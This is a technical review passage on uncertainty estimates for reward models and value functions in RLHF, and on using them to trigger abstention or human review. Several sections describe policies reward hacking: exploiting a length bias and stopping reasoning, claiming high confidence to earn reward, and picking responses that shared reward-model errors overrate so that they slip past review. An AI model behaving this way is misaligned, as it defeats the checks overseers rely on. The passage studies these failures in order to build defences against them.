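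A benchmark probably can't settle that, because an optimised policy may favour responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out policy training, arguing that the results would then reflect many influences besides the quality of the error bars. That is fair, but the error bars would have to work under those conditions.

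### Calibration while a policy trains

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration during training. They used mathematics problems with known answers, so they could check every reward against the truth. The reward came from their company's language model, which has about 27 billion parameters and estimated the probability that an answer was correct. They calibrated it once, with two parameters fitted to 1,024 answers from four other models, and then froze it.

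They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps and scored 25,600 of its answers during training. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model but took its probabilities from next-word predictions, as is usual. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to inflate the reward. The policy's accuracy on separate test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same gain as from training on the answer key.

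The calibration did not hold in a second run, which used only problems that the policy usually failed. The average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The ECE was 0.11, as large as the difference between those averages, so nearly all the error was in the direction of overconfidence. Reward hacking doesn't seem to be the cause, because the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%. The two calibration parameters didn't suit a set of answers that were mostly wrong.

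This is the most relevant calibration result so far, but it comes from one short run per reward on a small policy, in a subject where answers are clearly right or wrong. The reward was also a single probability from one model, with no separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, come closer to testing an error bar based on training noise. They took three policies with 14 billion parameters, whose earlier training had used different drift penalties, and trained each against an ensemble of three reward models. They tracked the ensemble's spread and each policy's accuracy on school mathematics. The average spread was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09 for the three policies, and their measure of reward hacking rose in the same order, from 31 to 43 to 146.

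Three values would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that a wide spread accompanies reward hacking. The measure is also unstable. It divides each reward by its starting value, and in one run it reached about minus three million. The correlation over time between spread and hacking matters most here, but it is described only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest", without figures.

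Agnihotri and Kapoor's set-up would allow a much better test. Someone could train a policy on problems with an answer key, using an ensemble of reward models as the reward, and check at every step whether the ensemble's spread still matches the size of its error.

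## Uncertainty about value functions in reinforcement learning

The tests so far checked scores for existing responses. A value function predicts future rewards, so its error bar has to account for all of them, not just the next one.

### Learning from later predictions

Suppose an agent works through a long task and a reward model scores each step. The value Q(s, a) is the average total reward that follows action a in state s. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount, often 0.99. The total splits into the next reward, r, and everything after it, which gives the Bellman equation:

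Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

In temporal-difference (TD) learning, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ · Q(s′, a′) after each step, without waiting for the full total. Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there, so the target depends on the network's own prediction for the next state. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 and a prediction of 50 give a target of 50.5. If the prediction should have been 40, the target is 9.9 too high, and further training passes the error back to earlier states.

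Uncertainty about a state's value has to include uncertainty about the values of the states that follow it. An agent may know exactly what reward the next step will earn and still be very unsure of the step's value, because it leads somewhere unfamiliar. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, call an uncertainty estimate "myopic" if it leaves out this later uncertainty.

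### How reward errors add up

Suppose each reward has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the discount is 0.99 and the task never ends. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their variances add:

variance = 0.1² / (1 − 0.99²) = 0.50, so the standard deviation is 0.71

If one error affects every step equally, nothing cancels:

standard deviation = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

In between, if every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is

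0.1² × [(1 − ρ) / (1 − γ²) + ρ / (1 − γ)²]

A developer who assumed independence would report a 95% interval of ±1.39. If the errors are Gaussian, it would contain the true value this often:

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the value error | Coverage of the ±1.39 interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 16% |
| 1 | 10 | 11% |

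A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to detect by testing single scores, yet it cuts coverage by 21 points. Assuming perfect correlation doesn't help much, because the resulting interval of ±19.6 would be 14 times too wide if the errors were independent. The error bar on each reward is the same in every row, so it isn't enough to determine how wide the interval should be.

Reward-model errors probably have a large component that is shared across steps. For example, a reward model that overrates confident wording will do so at every step. If an agent compares two actions that lead to equally long futures with the same error, the error cancels, as does the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores. But if one action finishes the task and the other continues it, the whole error of 10 stays in the comparison, and the agent may continue only because of that error.

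### The spread of returns

The total reward from one run is called the return. Returns vary even when the agent knows everything about its environment, because the environment can be random. Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the full distribution of returns. *Value Flows* (2025), a recent example, describes the variance of the returns as aleatoric and uses it to decide where predictions need the most refinement.

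*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a coin that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails to explain the difference between uncertainty about the average payoff and randomness in each payoff. With a uniform prior, the uncertainty about the average payoff has a standard deviation of 0.14 after five heads and five tails, and 0.016 after 500 of each. The standard deviation of a single payoff is 0.5 in both cases. An agent that treated this 0.5 as a lack of knowledge would keep asking for help even after it had learned the average payoff accurately.

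### Passing the error bar backwards

Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 with no reward, and ignore discounting. The two values are then equal, so their error bars should be too. Let Y be a random draw from the agent's beliefs about state 2, with mean m and standard deviation s, and let X be a draw for state 1, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Many variational methods, including value functions with dropout, draw X and Y independently and train on the squared difference. Its average is

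(μ − m)² + σ² + s²

The minimum is at μ = m and σ = 0, so state 1 gets the right average but no error bar, however uncertain state 2 is. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that this happens even if the inference is otherwise exact.

One remedy is to pass variances back explicitly. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, proved that a quantity u is never smaller than the posterior variance of the value if it satisfies

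u(s, a) = local uncertainty at (s, a) + average of u(s′, a′)

The local term covers what the agent doesn't know about the next reward and state. The paper's example shows why the recursion uses variances. One action earns a single reward, and another leads through H states that each have 1/H of the variance. The two actions' values are equally uncertain, but adding standard deviations along the chain would make the second look √H times as uncertain, about three times for H = 10.

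The proof assumes that an agent never returns to a state within an episode. Suppose it visits one state 100 times, and the reward there has an unknown error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding the 100 variances gives a standard deviation of 1 for the total reward, but the true figure is 10 because the error is the same on every visit. O'Donoghue and colleagues suggest removing loops by making a separate copy of the state for each time step, but the copies still share one error. A large network has the same problem even without loops, because one wrong weight can affect the estimates for thousands of states.

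*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) replaces an upper bound on the variance of values with an exact recursion that multiplies the variance by γ² at each step back. This tightens the error bar but doesn't help with errors that states share.

### Several complete value functions

The other remedy is to keep several value functions and train each on its own predictions for later states. If function A values state 2 at 12 and function B values it at 8, each function's own number is used to train its estimates for earlier states, so those estimates differ too. This also accounts for correlated errors without a formula. For example, a function whose rewards are all 0.1 too high ends up with a value that is 10 too high.

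*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) applied this to the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen. The network had ten output heads, each with its own targets. The agent picked a head at random at the start of each episode and followed it to the end, so it could pursue one strategy for many steps. The method is named after the bootstrap, but resampling the data made little difference in the games and would have required extra computation. In the main Atari experiments, every head therefore trained on all the data, and the heads differed only in their random starting weights. The agent reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than DQN and ended with similar scores.

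Random starting weights aren't always enough to keep the members of an ensemble different. If an agent has seen only zero rewards, every member can learn to predict zero everywhere, and the spread disappears although most of the environment is unexplored. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds a second random network to each member and never trains it. The trainable network learns to cancel the random one where there are data, and elsewhere the members still differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the method gives exact posterior samples if the labels also get random noise. The experiments measured learning speed and reward. In one, an agent had to swing up a pole and balance it, with a small penalty for each movement, and only the version with random priors ever earned a positive reward.

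Newer work has found two weaknesses in this design. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) fitted ten-member ensembles to clusters of points on a curve. The members' predictions lost their spread in the gaps between clusters, both in a plain ensemble and in one with the usual random priors. Priors built from random waves kept the spread, but they require the researcher to choose a length scale, which determines how quickly the error bar widens away from the data.

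The second weakness is specific to value functions. If g is the fixed random function, the trainable part of the network effectively learns from this reward:

r + γ · g(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

The last two terms are unrelated to the task, and TD learning spreads them through the value estimates as noise. Diaz-Bone and colleagues train separate parts of the network on the reward and on the random function to keep the two apart. Zanger and colleagues use a nearly identical expression. They train a network with g(s, a) − γ · g(s′, a′) as its only reward, so the correct value function is g itself. The network can recover g only where the data cover everything the policy will go on to do, and the squared gap between its output and g is the uncertainty. They prove that this equals the variance of an ensemble when the networks are infinitely wide.

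### Noise in every Q-update

Langevin Q-learning applies the idea behind SGLD to value functions. In *Provable and Practical*, Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023) add Gaussian noise to each weight update, so the current weights define a random draw of the value function. For environments that are linear in known features, they prove a limit on regret, the total reward the agent loses by not knowing the best policy from the start.

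The proof requires many noisy updates per episode, in proportion to the ratio between the highest and lowest curvature. For the footnote example's curvatures of 1 and 0.01, with 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, it requires about 2,700 updates per episode. The Atari agent used one, and replaced the plain noisy update with a version of Adam. It did well on eight games that are hard to explore, especially Gravitar and Venture, but the theorem doesn't show that its weights were posterior samples. *Langevin Soft Actor-Critic* (Ishfaq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to continuous control, and its main results are again about task performance.

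### Ensembles that share a target

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions itself. It needs to avoid actions whose values it can only guess, so many methods train an ensemble of Q-functions and combine their estimates cautiously, for example by taking the mean minus the standard deviation. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found in *Why So Pessimistic?* that many of these methods also used the cautious value as the training target for every member of the ensemble.

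Members A and B from the earlier example value an unfamiliar action in state 2 at 12 and 8. The mean is 10, the standard deviation is 2 and the cautious value is 8. A recorded action in state 1 leads to state 2 with no reward. With separate targets, A learns a value of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 for the recorded action and B learns 0.99 × 8 = 7.92. With the shared target, both learn 7.92.

Now add an action that isn't in the recordings, whose features are exactly the reverse of the recorded action's. A linear network with no constant term gives it the same value with the opposite sign:

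| Targets | Action | A | B | Mean | Standard deviation | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Recorded | 11.88 | 7.92 | 9.90 | 1.98 | 7.92 |
| Own | Reversed | −11.88 | −7.92 | −9.90 | 1.98 | −11.88 |
| Shared | Recorded | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.92 | 0 | 7.92 |
| Shared | Reversed | −7.92 | −7.92 | −7.92 | 0 | −7.92 |

Sharing the target removes the error bar from both actions without adding any information about state 2. The cautious value stays low for the recorded action, but for the reversed one it is −7.92, higher than the −9.90 the ensemble would give with no caution.

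The example is contrived, but when Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with small random datasets and linear models, the penalty became a bonus for at least one action in 221 of them. In harder tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze using recordings of other journeys. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely. Changing two lines of code gave each network its own targets, and in the two largest mazes an ensemble of 64 such networks scored 73 and 71, compared with 40 and 48 for a strong earlier method.

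Ensembles that take less compute, such as several heads on one network, failed in the mazes under most settings. But for reward models, Ahmed and colleagues found three heads about as protective as three whole networks. Compute is still a concern in recent work such as *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also uses ensemble disagreement as a penalty.

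Separate targets don't help if all the members learn from the same reward model. If that model overestimates the reward by 0.1 at every step, every value function will be 10 too high and the spread won't show it. If each value function had its own reward model, the spread would also reflect disagreement about rewards, but not errors that all the reward models share.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when the Q-functions in an ensemble disagree or when simulated annotators disagree. This cut reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6%. But the method assumes that the reward's expected error is bounded by an increasing function of those two uncertainties, and an error shared by all the Q-functions and annotators increases neither.

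### What exploration and reward can show

Nearly all these experiments measured how fast an agent learned or how much reward it earned. These results show that the spread was useful for choosing actions, but they are weak evidence that it was the right size, because an agent can do well even when the spread is much too large or too small.

In one Atari game, Ishfaq and colleagues varied the temperature, which sets how widely the value estimates spread, and the agent's scores changed little. Their theorem requires a spread that grows with the square root of the number of features, a factor that no exact posterior contains. Wide error bars often help exploration because they make an agent try more things.

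Diaz-Bone and colleagues give a clearer example. Their method originally passed signed errors back through time, so positive and negative errors could cancel. When they passed back the errors' absolute sizes instead, the agent explored better. But this treats all the errors as if they had the same sign, so the result no longer represents the distribution of plausible values.

The offline results need the same caution. Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned the size of the penalty to maximize reward, and in the mazes the best settings subtracted four or eight standard deviations from the mean value. If the errors were Gaussian and the standard deviations correct, the true value would be more than four standard deviations below the mean only about three times in 100,000. The need for such large penalties suggests that the standard deviations were too small for the actions the policy tended to choose,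 though large penalties may also help for other reasons.

### Comparing predictions with returns

A direct test is to run the policy many times from the same state and compare the average return with the predicted interval. One run isn't enough, because its return also reflects the environment's randomness. This test may be impossible with only offline recordings. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that long-term returns aren't directly observed in that setting and have to be inferred through the Bellman equation. It corrects the predicted values after training and proves limits on the remaining error.

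Bellman errors, which measure how far predictions are from satisfying the Bellman equation, can be small even when the predicted values are far off. *UNIQ* (2026) uses these errors to calibrate an ensemble's spread by conformal prediction. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value function that is 10 too high everywhere misses its Bellman targets by only 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1. If the values are too high because they were learned from a reward model whose rewards are 0.1 too high, and the test uses that model's rewards, the Bellman error is zero.

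Diaz-Bone and colleagues came closer to a direct test on the pole-balancing task. They fixed a policy, learned its value function and compared the uncertainty with the actual error. Separating the reward from the random prior improved the correlation between uncertainty and error at every length scale they tried. It also improved the detection of unfamiliar states and brought the predicted value of the starting state closer to the average observed return. However, the correlation and the detection score don't depend on the overall width of the error bars, so they don't measure calibration.

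### Value heads in language models

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, trains a value function alongside the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the value function as an extra copy of the language model that makes a prediction at each token. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), many recent reasoning systems have dropped the value function and instead compare several answers to the same prompt.

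Mathematics problems with known answers make these value functions easy to test. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, usually without a discount, so the value of a partial answer is the probability that it will lead to a correct final answer. *Start Classifying* (2026) estimated that probability by having the policy finish each partial answer 256 times, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03.

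The usual value function, trained on squared error, was overconfident about partial answers that were likely to fail. On one set of competition problems, its average prediction was 0.60 for answers that turned out wrong and 0.77 for correct ones. The paper's alternative predicts a distribution over 101 possible values and uses the average. This cut the expected calibration error by 18%, but the average predictions were about 0.46 for wrong answers and 0.54 for correct ones, so better calibration did not widen the gap between the two groups. The predicted distribution mostly describes how the answer might turn out, like the payoff of a single coin flip, rather than the error in the estimated value.

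Overconfidence also affects process reward models, which score the steps of an unfinished solution. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that leading models often overestimate the chance of eventual success. Even an accurate forecast of success doesn't identify which step is wrong. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the value did not drop at the step with the underlying mistake.

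Li and colleagues used a frozen value function as the only reward. The function separated right from wrong answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.96, but its outputs were not reliable probabilities. Across nine checkpoints from one training run, the best threshold for accepting an answer ranged from 0.46 to 1.08, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The function also scored longer answers lower than shorter ones to the same problem, even when both were right or both were wrong.

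A policy trained on the raw score exploited this bias and stopped reasoning. The researchers then used 512 answers with known results to correct the score for length and set a threshold. They rewarded the policy only with a pass or a fail, and it did as well as one trained on the true answers.

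## Using uncertainty to abstain or call for review

An error bar can improve safety only if a system acts on it. Suppose a chatbot can either send an answer or pass it to a person first. If p is the probability that the answer is a mistake, sending it costs p times the cost of a mistake on average. Review is therefore worthwhile when

p > cost of review / cost of a mistake

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* traces this to Chow's 1957 work. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses Chow's rule in log-odds, so that the system should act without review if its log-odds of being right exceed log((M − R) / R), where M is the loss from a mistake and R is the loss from a review. If M is 100 and R is 5, the threshold is log 19, or 2.94. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds are the gap between two answers' scores, so the system should choose between them without review only if the gap is above 2.94.

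The rule assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch only 80%, each review prevents fewer mistakes on average, so the threshold rises from 5% to 6.25%.

### A threshold of 5%

With these costs, suppose the system reports a 2% chance of a mistake when the true chance is 10%. It acts without review because the report implies an expected loss of 2, but the actual expected loss is 10, twice the cost of a review. If the true chance were 4%, the report would still be wrong by a factor of two, but acting without review would be the right decision. If the system reports 10% when the true chance is 2%, it calls for an unnecessary review, which costs 3 more on average than acting without one. Calibration errors therefore matter most when they move a case across the threshold.

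The footnote example shows how easily that happens. The reward model gives a bonus of 0.4 to an answer with ten footnotes, and the system must decide whether to prefer it to an otherwise identical answer without any. Preferring it is a mistake if the true bonus is below zero. With Gaussian error bars, the methods covered so far give these decisions:

| Source of the error bar | Standard deviation | Probability of a mistake | Decision |
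|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 0.41 | 16% | Review |
| Bayesian linear head as in *RewardUQ* | 0.20 | 2.5% | Act alone |
| MC dropout at a rate of 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.1% | Act alone |
| Settled SGD jitter | 0.057 | Practically zero | Act alone |

An error bar half the correct width is enough to reverse the decision.

### Judging a threshold

Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles alone at a given threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Sending more cases to review lowers coverage, and it should also lower selective risk if the uncertainty estimate is informative. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, and by the selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

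Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare the curve with the best one possible. A system that is right 95% of the time could handle 95% of cases without error if it ranked them perfectly. They divide the gap between the two curves into label noise, a model that is too limited, poor ranking, a finite test sample, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Recalibration that only rescales the probabilities does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes how the cases are ranked.

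Calibration does help with choosing a threshold. If a system understates every probability fivefold, a 1% threshold on its raw reports gives the same decisions as a 5% threshold on corrected ones. Hahami and colleagues suspect that the freely chosen multiplier λ on the variance penalty in reward-model ensembles may similarly be compensating for miscalibration.

Finding the correction requires new labels, though sometimes not many. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used 200 labelled multiple-choice questions to recalibrate three versions of an 8-billion-parameter language model. On 800 other questions from the same subjects, expected calibration error fell by 40% to 64%. The correction was more flexible than rescaling and could change which option ranked first. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

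### Twenty errors that disagreement cannot find

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. It measures uncertainty by how much several sampled models disagree. The models disagree strongly on 30 of the errors. On the other 20, they all make the same mistake, for example because they share a pretrained model, and they agree as closely as they do on the 950 correct decisions.

The table is generous to the method, because it assumes that the 30 detectable errors have the highest disagreement of all. A review costs 5:

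| Cases sent to review | Errors left | Selective risk | Total cost if a mistake costs 100 | Total cost if a mistake costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5.0% | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| The 30 with most disagreement | 20 | 2.1% | 2,150 | 20,150 |
| Those 30 and half of the rest | 10 | 2.1% | 3,575 | 12,575 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | – | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The 50 errors, found by a perfect ranking | 0 | 0% | 250 | 250 |

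The first 30 reviews are well worth the effort. After that, disagreement doesn't distinguish the 20 remaining errors from the correct decisions, so choosing further cases to review is effectively random. Further reviews catch some errors but don't lower the 2.1% error rate among accepted cases.

If a mistake costs 100, accepting a 2.1% risk of error is reasonable. If it costs 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.5% and a person should review every case. A system that treats agreement as near certainty would still act alone on 970 cases and lose 20,150. Recalibrating on fresh labels would correct the stated probability of error for the whole group to 2.1%. That would be enough for the system to make the right decision, but only by sending every case to review.

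### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

The reviewer can also be another AI system. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much slower language model that reasons before giving a verdict. They built the reward model on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on 6,766 preference pairs. It reads two responses together and predicts the difference between their rewards, which avoids the arbitrary constant in single scores.

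Their uncertainty score comes from a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP). Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its input, which helps the network's last hidden state reflect how far a pair is from the training data. A fixed layer of random cosine waves turns that state into a list of features, φ. The score is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀVφ), where V⁻¹ = τI + the sum over training pairs of p(1 − p) φφᵀ

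Here p is the predicted probability of a preference, and λ and τ are constants. The middle of the formula is the variance from the Bayesian linear head, including the weights p(1 − p) that *RewardUQ* leaves out. The value of u is close to 1 for a pair that resembles many training pairs and grows for less familiar pairs. After two passes of ordinary training, a third pass with the model's weights frozen computes V. Each comparison then takes one run of one model.

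If u is above a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1. To check that u was picking useful pairs, Xu and colleagues also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and the harder RM-Bench:

| Benchmark | Calls to the judge | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
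| | 274 (9.2%) | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| | 719 (24.1%) | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| | 1,270 (42.5%) | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| | All 2,985 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| | 1,285 (10.7%) | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| | 3,188 (26.7%) | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| | 5,270 (44.1%) | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| | All 11,943 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge achieves 86% of the improvement the judge could offer, compared with 36% when the same number are chosen at random. Uncertain pairs take the judge longer, but routing by uncertainty is still more accurate for the same judging time. In about 540 seconds, the judge could assess either 719 uncertain pairs, which gives 90.6% accuracy, or 1,270 random ones, which gives 89.1%.

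The score still does not detect errors reliably. On a conference poster, Xu and colleagues report that its correlation with accuracy was −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. In the RM-Bench run that sent the most pairs to DeepSeek-R1 without sending all of them, about 2,160 comparisons were still wrong. DeepSeek-R1 makes about 1,420 errors on the whole benchmark, so even if all of those were on pairs it received, the reward model made about 740 errors on the 6,673 pairs it kept, a selective risk of at least 11%. On RewardBench's safety questions, random routing was more accurate than routing by uncertainty at the two largest numbers of calls (91.6% against 90.0% at 1,270 calls), possibly because the uncertain pairs were mostly about other subjects.

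Random routing is also a weak baseline. A natural alternative would be to route the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, which needs no Gaussian process.

A further test used the combined system's reward to train a policy. Sending 18.3% of comparisons, chosen by uncertainty, gave a win rate of 29.8% on one benchmark of difficult prompts. The win rate was 28.5% when 17.5% were chosen at random and 28.1% when none were sent. The results are encouraging, but the differences are small.

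The SNGP score measures distance from the training data and does not come from training noise, so it could in principle flag an unfamiliar response that every member of an ensemble overrates. It can't flag a bias that raters showed throughout the training data, because responses with that bias resemble that data.

### Disagreement between raters and between models

Xu and colleagues don't call the judge when the predicted gap is small but u is low. They take a small gap as a sign that people disagree about the pair, which a stronger judge can do little to resolve.

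In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) measured the two kinds of disagreement separately. They trained on responses with numerical ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. Their reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each attribute, and they used the sum of the variances to measure disagreement between raters. To measure disagreement between models, they trained three such models with different seeds and took the largest gap between their rewards.

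The predicted variance depends on how it is trained. One version was trained by drawing a random score from the predicted distribution and minimising its squared distance from the rating. This pushes the variance towards zero, as with value functions trained on squared differences. This version scored 92.9% on RewardBench, against 91.7% for a version trained to maximise the probability of the ratings. Lou and colleagues used the second version for their uncertainty experiments. Its variance covers whatever the model can't predict about the ratings, so it can also include the model's own errors.

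On 2,000 held-out prompts, removing responses with high uncertainty made the remaining judgements more accurate, whichever measure was used. This supports using either measure to trigger abstention or review, though pairs with low uncertainty may simply be easier. Both measures were also higher on unfamiliar inputs, but these were arithmetic problems, which are a poor stand-in for responses that a policy has learned to exploit.

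Lou and colleagues also used the filter when training a policy on pairs ranked by their reward model. Training on all the pairs made the policy worse, but training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty made it better than a policy trained with the recommended reward model. In a separate experiment with PPO, the policy beat its starting model 60.2% of the time without an uncertainty penalty. Penalising responses above an uncertainty threshold raised that figure, but the strictest thresholds helped less because they left too few usable responses.

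Lou and colleagues discard data when either kind of uncertainty is high. That works for filtering, where the only choice is to keep a pair or drop it. A deployed system has more options, and the right one depends on the cause of the uncertainty. In the example of the two answers about the sky, three versions of the reward model put the probability that a rater prefers A at 0.90, 0.69 and 0.35. Averaged over the three versions, choosing A disappoints 35% of raters. If a review showed which version is correct, the system would switch to B in the third case, and the average would fall to 25%. If disappointing a rater counts as a loss of 100, the review reduces the expected loss by 10, which is more than the loss of 5 from the review itself.

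If all three versions agree on 0.65, choosing A again disappoints 35% of raters, but learning more about their average preference changes nothing. Asking one reviewer and following the answer would be worse than always choosing A. Since the reviewer would choose A with probability 0.65, the answer would match another rater's only 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time, compared with 65% for always choosing A. It would be more useful to ask this particular user, offer both answers, or settle whose preference should count. A threshold on the probability of a mistake gives the same result in both cases, so the rule should instead weigh the time and money a review takes against how much the review is expected to reduce the loss.

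### When the inputs drift

Training a policy changes its responses, so a threshold chosen beforehand can go out of date. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this by periodically retraining the reward model during policy training, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved summaries and chatbot answers.

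For models that score unfinished solutions, drift can even change the correct score. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error of such a model into two parts:

score − success rate now = (score − old success rate) + (old success rate − success rate now)

The old success rate is how often the policy that generated the training data finished the solution correctly. Suppose that was 40% and the current policy manages 70%. A reward model that learned the old rate perfectly is now wrong by 30 percentage points. Every member of an ensemble trained on the same data would be wrong by about the same amount, and their disagreement would reflect only errors in learning the old rate.

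### When training rewards confidence

Training can also change the signal that triggers abstention or review. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied one such signal, the confidence a model states in words. They gave a reward model two versions of each response that raters had rejected, one with a high confidence score attached and one with a low score. The reward model rated the high-confidence version higher in 2,598 cases and the low-confidence version higher in 374. A policy trained against this reward model can therefore raise its reward by claiming to be sure, even when it is wrong.

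Leng and colleagues compared models' calibration before and after PPO on six question sets, with two base models and two styles of prompt. Ordinary PPO lowered the expected calibration error in 13 of the 24 comparisons, although their text describes it as harming calibration. When the training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model scored the stated confidence too, the error rose in 15 of the 24. After this training, the Llama model's stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six sets when it answered directly, making it almost useless for deciding which answers to review. Retraining the reward model to prefer low confidence on rejected answers reduced the calibration error in most cases.

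Rewarding correct answers can cause overconfidence too. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to an 8-billion-parameter model. Average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of the calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. A rule that flagged every answer with confidence below 0.9 for review would have caught a large share before training and very few afterwards.

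Training can also worsen the ranking of answers by confidence, which rescaling can't repair. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found that accuracy rose during GRPO while confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They prove that GRPO in effect maximises the average confidence gap between right and wrong answers, rather than the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. If one gap grows from 1 to 5 while another falls from 0.5 to −1, the average improves even though the second pair is now in the wrong order. An objective that concentrates on badly ordered pairs avoided this problem. On a set of competition problems, it gave a 7-billion-parameter model an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.54 under GRPO, with similar accuracy.

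Harmful rewards do not always have a clear effect. Sahoo rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain, but its calibration error rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance. The model often did not agree with the planted answers, and the training was short.

Another approach is to reward abstention directly. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between for "uncertain". On mathematics problems, a strong model almost never abstained, while a weaker one ended up abstaining on every problem when the reward for abstaining was 0.5 or more.

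Chow's rule partly explains this. With a reward of 0.5, abstaining earns more expected reward than answering whenever the chance of a right answer is below 50%, and the weaker model initially answered only 19% of problems correctly on average. But it could solve some problems, so it should not have abstained on all of them. To fix this, Zeng and colleagues adjusted the reward for abstaining according to the mix of right, wrong and uncertain answers in each group. The weaker model then abstained selectively, and 28% of the answers it gave were correct.

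These studies measured a policy's confidence in its own answers, not disagreement between reward models, but a policy can also learn to avoid triggering reviews based on disagreement. In the example with 1,000 decisions, about 2% of the cases without disagreement were shared errors. Suppose a policy generates 16 responses that don't trigger a review and sends the highest-scoring one. If a response that every reward model overrates always scores highest, the chance of sending one is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%. The error rate among accepted cases rises fourteenfold, while the review rate stays the same.

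### Review rates and audits

Monitoring the review rate takes almost no effort and would catch several of these failures. If a system normally sends 5% of cases to review, 1,000 cases should produce about 50 reviews, give or take 14. A fall to 10 could mean training has inflated the system's confidence, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment, and a rise to 200 could mean the inputs have changed. But a fall could also mean the policy has improved, and the rate stays the same when a policy exploits shared errors.

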